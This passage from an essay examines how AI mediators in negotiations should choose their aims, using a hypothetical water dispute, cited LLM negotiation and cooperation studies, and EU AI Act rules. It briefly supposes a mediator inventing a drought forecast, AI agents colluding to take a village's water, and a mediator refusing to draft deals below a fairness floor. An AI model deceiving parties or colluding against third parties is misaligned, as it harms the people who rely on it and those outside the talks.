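A cooling-off period would give the parties time to reconsider before the agreement becomes binding, but it would have to be long. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

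Ten months without a deal on the river would waste about 25 units of water, and the upstream district could use the time to build a dam. The districts could avoid the waste by signing for one season and deciding later whether to continue. But a party that changes its mind by then may have forgotten a good argument rather than recovered from manipulation.

Another approach is to limit the harm the mediator's influence can do. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain on their own. Once a pair had agreed, an LLM interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal. The original deal stood unless both accepted the new one. Each side could compare the proposal with the written agreement they already had, so the LLM had little room to misdescribe what would happen if they said no.

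Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87 percent). The proposals changed the price in only two cases and mostly added terms on matters such as payment and domain transfer. People who went through this process were also more satisfied with their final agreement than people who only negotiated (5.6 versus 4.9 out of 7).

Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the LLM routinely found deals that were better for at least one side and worse for neither. But people might also accept a proposal because an apparently neutral system presents it as good for everyone. Yang and Nyarko didn't score what the deals were really worth to each side, so they can't rule this out.

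The method also leaves the original bargain largely in place. If the districts had already signed an 89–11 split, the system might improve the drought rules and gate inspections, but the upstream district would have no reason to give back any water.

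## Who should set the mediator's aim, and how can the aims be combined?

Safeguards can help keep a mediator honest, but someone still has to choose its aim. That could be the parties, the company that builds the mediator, whoever deploys it, or a legislature.

### Choosing a standard before the numbers are known

The parties have the strongest claim to set the aim, since mediation depends on their consent. But once they know the numbers, choosing a standard is much the same as choosing a division. Upstream can see that it would get 80 units under equal gains and only 65 under the largest total, so it will claim to favor equality on principle.

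The districts might agree more easily if they chose earlier. Suppose a survey will soon show that water is worth 2 per unit in one district and 1 in the other, and both think either district is equally likely to have the higher value. Everything else is as before.

| Rule chosen in advance | Gains if water is worth more downstream (upstream, downstream) | Gains if water is worth more upstream | Average gains |
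|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5, 50 | 60, 0 | 32.5, 25 |
| Nash | 15, 30 | 30, 15 | 22.5, 22.5 |
| Egalitarian | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

On average, both districts do best under the utilitarian rule. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who don't know which position they will end up in should choose the rule with the best average result. Rawls thought that people choosing principles of justice should compare the worst positions instead. Here that favors the egalitarian rule, which guarantees each district 20. Districts that don't know the numbers have much less room to argue from self-interest, but they can still disagree about how much risk to take.

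They may also regret their choice. If the survey shows that water is worth more upstream, the utilitarian rule leaves the downstream district with no gain, and a mediator can't make it sign. The other two rules always give both districts a gain that they would lose by walking out.

Real districts also know too much for this to work perfectly. The upstream district knows its position on the river and probably has a fair idea of what its crops are worth. The districts would have to fix their no-deal figures at the same time as the rule, or the upstream district could build a dam to improve its figure before the rule was applied. The fishing village below them also has no part in choosing the rule.

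### AI agents that vote on a mediator

If AI agents negotiate for the parties, they could also help choose the mediator. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs play four games in which each player does better by being selfish, but all do worse if everyone is selfish than if everyone cooperates. In the best known of these, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3.

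In one version of each game, players could hand their move to what the researchers call a mediator. It follows a public list of moves, which depend on how many players delegate to it, and doesn't help anyone talk or propose terms. Each player proposed a list, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Players then chose whether to delegate or act alone.

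In the prisoner's dilemma, a good list has the mediator cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. If your opponent delegates, you get 2 points by delegating too but only 1 by defecting on your own, because the mediator then defects for your opponent. If your opponent doesn't delegate and you do, the mediator defects for you, which is your best move.

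The newer models almost always defected without such help. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the six models averaged 0.07 without help and 0.70 with mediators. Contracts that let players pay each other did somewhat better (0.80), and repeated play with the same partner did worse (0.59). When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, the score with mediation reached 1.

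In three of the four games, the models unanimously approved at least one proposed mediator 70 to 90 percent of the time. But some models made poor use of the chosen mediator. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often failed to delegate and averaged 0.24 with mediators, while the best models averaged about 0.87. A district with an outdated AI negotiator might lose out in the same way, even under a mediator it had voted for.

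These games leave out the hardest part of the river dispute, the disagreement over what is fair, because full cooperation gave every player the same number of points. If one district voted for a mediator that favors 80–20 and the other for one that favors 65–35, the vote would be a tie, and the standard would be picked at random.

Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents can cooperate at other people's expense. Both districts could approve a mediator that gives them all of the village's water.

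### Developers and operators

In practice, the developer often sets the mediator's aim by default, through what it rewards in training and the instructions it writes. One advantage is that a strong party can't change the aim halfway through the talks.

But a company paid for each settlement earns as much from an 89–11 split as from a 75–25 one. It also applies the same default to thousands of disputes, so a badly chosen one would push every agreement in the same direction. Human mediators have different ideas of fairness, so their mistakes differ.

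The operator, who deploys the system, may know the river better. A basin authority that answers to both districts could reasonably choose a standard for them, but a bank that has lent money to one district could not, at least not without telling the other about the loan.

Developers are most justified in setting limits that no honest party would object to, such as a ban on inventing forecasts. But expertise in building LLMs doesn't help much in deciding whether equal gains matter more than the largest total gain.

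### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include some AI used in alternative dispute resolution, a term that covers arbitration and mediation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for classifying an AI system used in dispute resolution as high-risk: a dispute resolution body uses it in proceedings that have legal effects for the parties, and it helps that body interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to the case. An arbitrator's award generally has legal effects, but according to the Commission a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation doesn't, so most AI mediators would fall outside the high-risk class.

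The boundary isn't entirely clear, because EU law also lets parties have a mediated agreement made enforceable, like a court judgment. The Commission wants legal effects checked case by case under national law. But a mediator that only calculates a Nash division might fail the second condition anyway, since it doesn't apply law.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but a law adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this class of system, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that these won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

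Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a mediator that invents a drought forecast to get a signature. The law firm COBALT notes that the postponement left the Act's transparency duties in place. Since August 2026, developers have had to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

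The EU's 2025 amendments to its rules on out-of-court consumer disputes require that the parties be told when automation plays a part in decisions about their case, and allow them to ask for a human to review the outcome.

The Act therefore treats the freedom to refuse as a safeguard. That makes sense in a dispute over a refund, but it is less convincing in one over a river, where a downstream district that refuses goes back to 10 units and the village can't refuse at all. Even for high-risk systems, the duties cover matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight, but don't specify whether a developer should propose 75–25 or 80–20.

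Guidance for arbitrators is mostly meant to keep a human responsible for the decision. A 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a London-based professional body, allows arbitrators to use AI tools but not to delegate their power to decide. The American Arbitration Association has a human arbitrator review what its AI Arbitrator generates. In mediation, the parties already make the final decision, so a similar rule would do little to settle what the mediator should aim for.

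The American Model Standards for mediators predate LLMs, but their principle of informed choice applies to AI mediators too. Parties probably can't make an informed choice of mediator without knowing the mediator's aim.

A sensible arrangement would let the parties choose between standards that affect only themselves, while the law protects people outside the talks and the developer prohibits deception. But a strong party could still refuse every standard except the one it likes, and on many rivers no law protects a village left out of the talks.

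### Four designs

A mediator can use one aim to draft proposals and another to decide what counts as an agreement. The table shows four ways to combine the aims in the river case. After the dam, upstream can secure 80 units without a deal, while downstream can secure only 5. The village needs 10 of the units that now run past both districts.

| Design | Before the dam | After the dam | The village |
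|---|---|---|---|
| Declared rule (Nash) | Proposes 75–25 | Proposes 87.5–12.5 | Left out unless the rule counts it |
| Floor of 20 units for downstream | Drafts deals from 65–35 to 80–20 | Can draft only 80–20, which gains upstream nothing | Can have a floor of its own |
| Menu of fair divisions | Offers 65–35 to 80–20 | Offers 80–20 to 90–10 | Parties see the harm but can ignore it |
| Procedure only | Allows any deal, even 89–11 | Allows any deal, even 94–6 | Gets a hearing but no protection |

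### A declared rule for proposals

In this design, the mediator announces a rule at the start and uses it to pick one proposal from the acceptable range. The parties can accept the proposal, reject it or agree on something else.

This protects both districts' right to refuse and makes upstream's bluff less effective. When upstream opens with 89–11, downstream can point to a public proposal of 75–25. Anyone with the same figures can repeat the calculation, so the mediator has less room to favor one side.

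Under this design, the mediator does not judge the no-deal outcomes themselves, so a party can still gain by exaggerating its own or by building a dam. After the dam, the mediator recommends 87.5–12.5, and calling this division fair makes it harder for downstream to complain. It would be more honest to call it "the Nash division, given what each side can do without a deal".

The rule also produces a proposal whenever the acceptable range contains any gains to divide, even if nothing in that range is fair. If downstream needs 20 units for drinking water, 12.5 isn't enough, but the formula doesn't reflect this. It also leaves no water for the village.

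### A fairness floor

A floor rules out the worst deals and lets the parties choose among the rest. For example, a mediator might refuse to draft any agreement that gives the downstream party less than the 20 units of water it needs for drinking.

Before the dam, this could help downstream a lot. Upstream gains 20 from an 80–20 deal and nothing if the talks fail, so if it believes the mediator won't give in, it does better to offer 20 units. Downstream then gains 20 instead of the 2 it would have gained from an 89–11 deal.

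But the upstream party can write an 89–11 agreement itself or ask another program to do it. The mediator's refusal matters only if the mediator provides something the parties can't easily replace, such as flow data that both sides trust or an approval that a court or lender requires.

The floor rules out deals that both parties would have preferred to no deal. After the dam, the only efficient deal that meets the floor is 80–20, which upstream has no reason to sign. Without a deal, downstream, the district the floor was meant to protect, gets 5 units instead of the 12.5 it might have got under the declared rule.

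The mediator could make an exception and help with a one-season deal that states that 12.5 units is less than downstream needs. The deal would get some water to people now, and that statement would make it a weak precedent. But upstream would also learn that the mediator is willing to go below the floor, and might ask for the same exception every year.

Of the four designs, a floor offers the most protection to people who aren't at the talks. If the mediator sets aside 10 units for the village, the districts have 90 to share, and the Nash solution gives them 70 and 20. Their joint gains fall from 45 to 30. After the dam, no deal can satisfy everyone, because upstream's 80 units, downstream's 20 and the village's 10 add up to 110, and only 100 are available.

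A public body should preferably set a floor like the village's, since the districts could fairly object to a software company giving away their water. South Africa's National Water Act of 1998, for example, reserves water for basic human needs and for ecosystems before other users receive theirs.

### A menu of fair divisions

The mediator could also present several divisions, explain the idea of fairness behind each, and let the parties choose. Before the dam, the four bargaining solutions give divisions of 65–35, 75–25, 76.4–23.6 and 80–20.

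This leaves a question of values to the parties and keeps 89–11 off the list, but it gives them no clear recommendation. Upstream will prefer 80–20 and downstream 65–35, though they will be arguing over 15 units instead of 25. They could choose one division by taking turns striking out the one they like least. They would end up with 76.4–23.6 if upstream goes first and 75–25 if downstream does.

Whoever chooses which divisions the mediator lists has a lot of influence. Upstream might propose a division in proportion to present use, which would give it 85.7 units. Downstream might propose equal shares per person, which upstream would refuse if downstream has far more people. A mediator that lists only divisions both parties would accept would then include upstream's proposal and leave out downstream's, although many people would find downstream's just as fair.

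This bias gets worse as power becomes more unequal. After the dam, no option on the mediator's list gives downstream more than 20 units. The mediator could keep 75–25 on the list and note that upstream would now reject it. Downstream would still have to settle for less, but it would know how much it had lost because of the dam and could use that figure in court or in later talks.

The menu could also show how much water each division leaves for the village. The districts might be embarrassed to choose one that leaves it none, but nothing else would stop them.

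### Procedure without proposals

A mediator can also leave the terms to the parties. It decides who speaks when, gives both districts the same flow records and checks that they understand what they are signing. Because it makes no proposals, it can't reveal a party's secrets through them, so the parties can tell it more.

This design protects the parties' control over the terms only if the system doesn't help shape those terms. Hale and Gratch's AI mediator often suggested trade-offs, so a developer would have to test whether this system does too.

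The parties may also miss a better deal. If they settle on 62–30, the mediator can ask whether any water is unused, but it can't suggest 65–35.

When power is very unequal, the weaker side gets a good hearing but may still accept a 94–6 split against it. The mediator doesn't compare the terms with any standard, so it can't warn the weaker side that no fair division is available. The design therefore works best where the weaker side has a real alternative, such as a court that would hear its case.

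The mediator could refuse to start until the village has a representative at the talks, but the districts could still sign a deal despite that representative's objections. A veto would protect the village better. However, the 30 units that the districts are losing all flow past the village, so it could block every deal until the districts paid for its consent.
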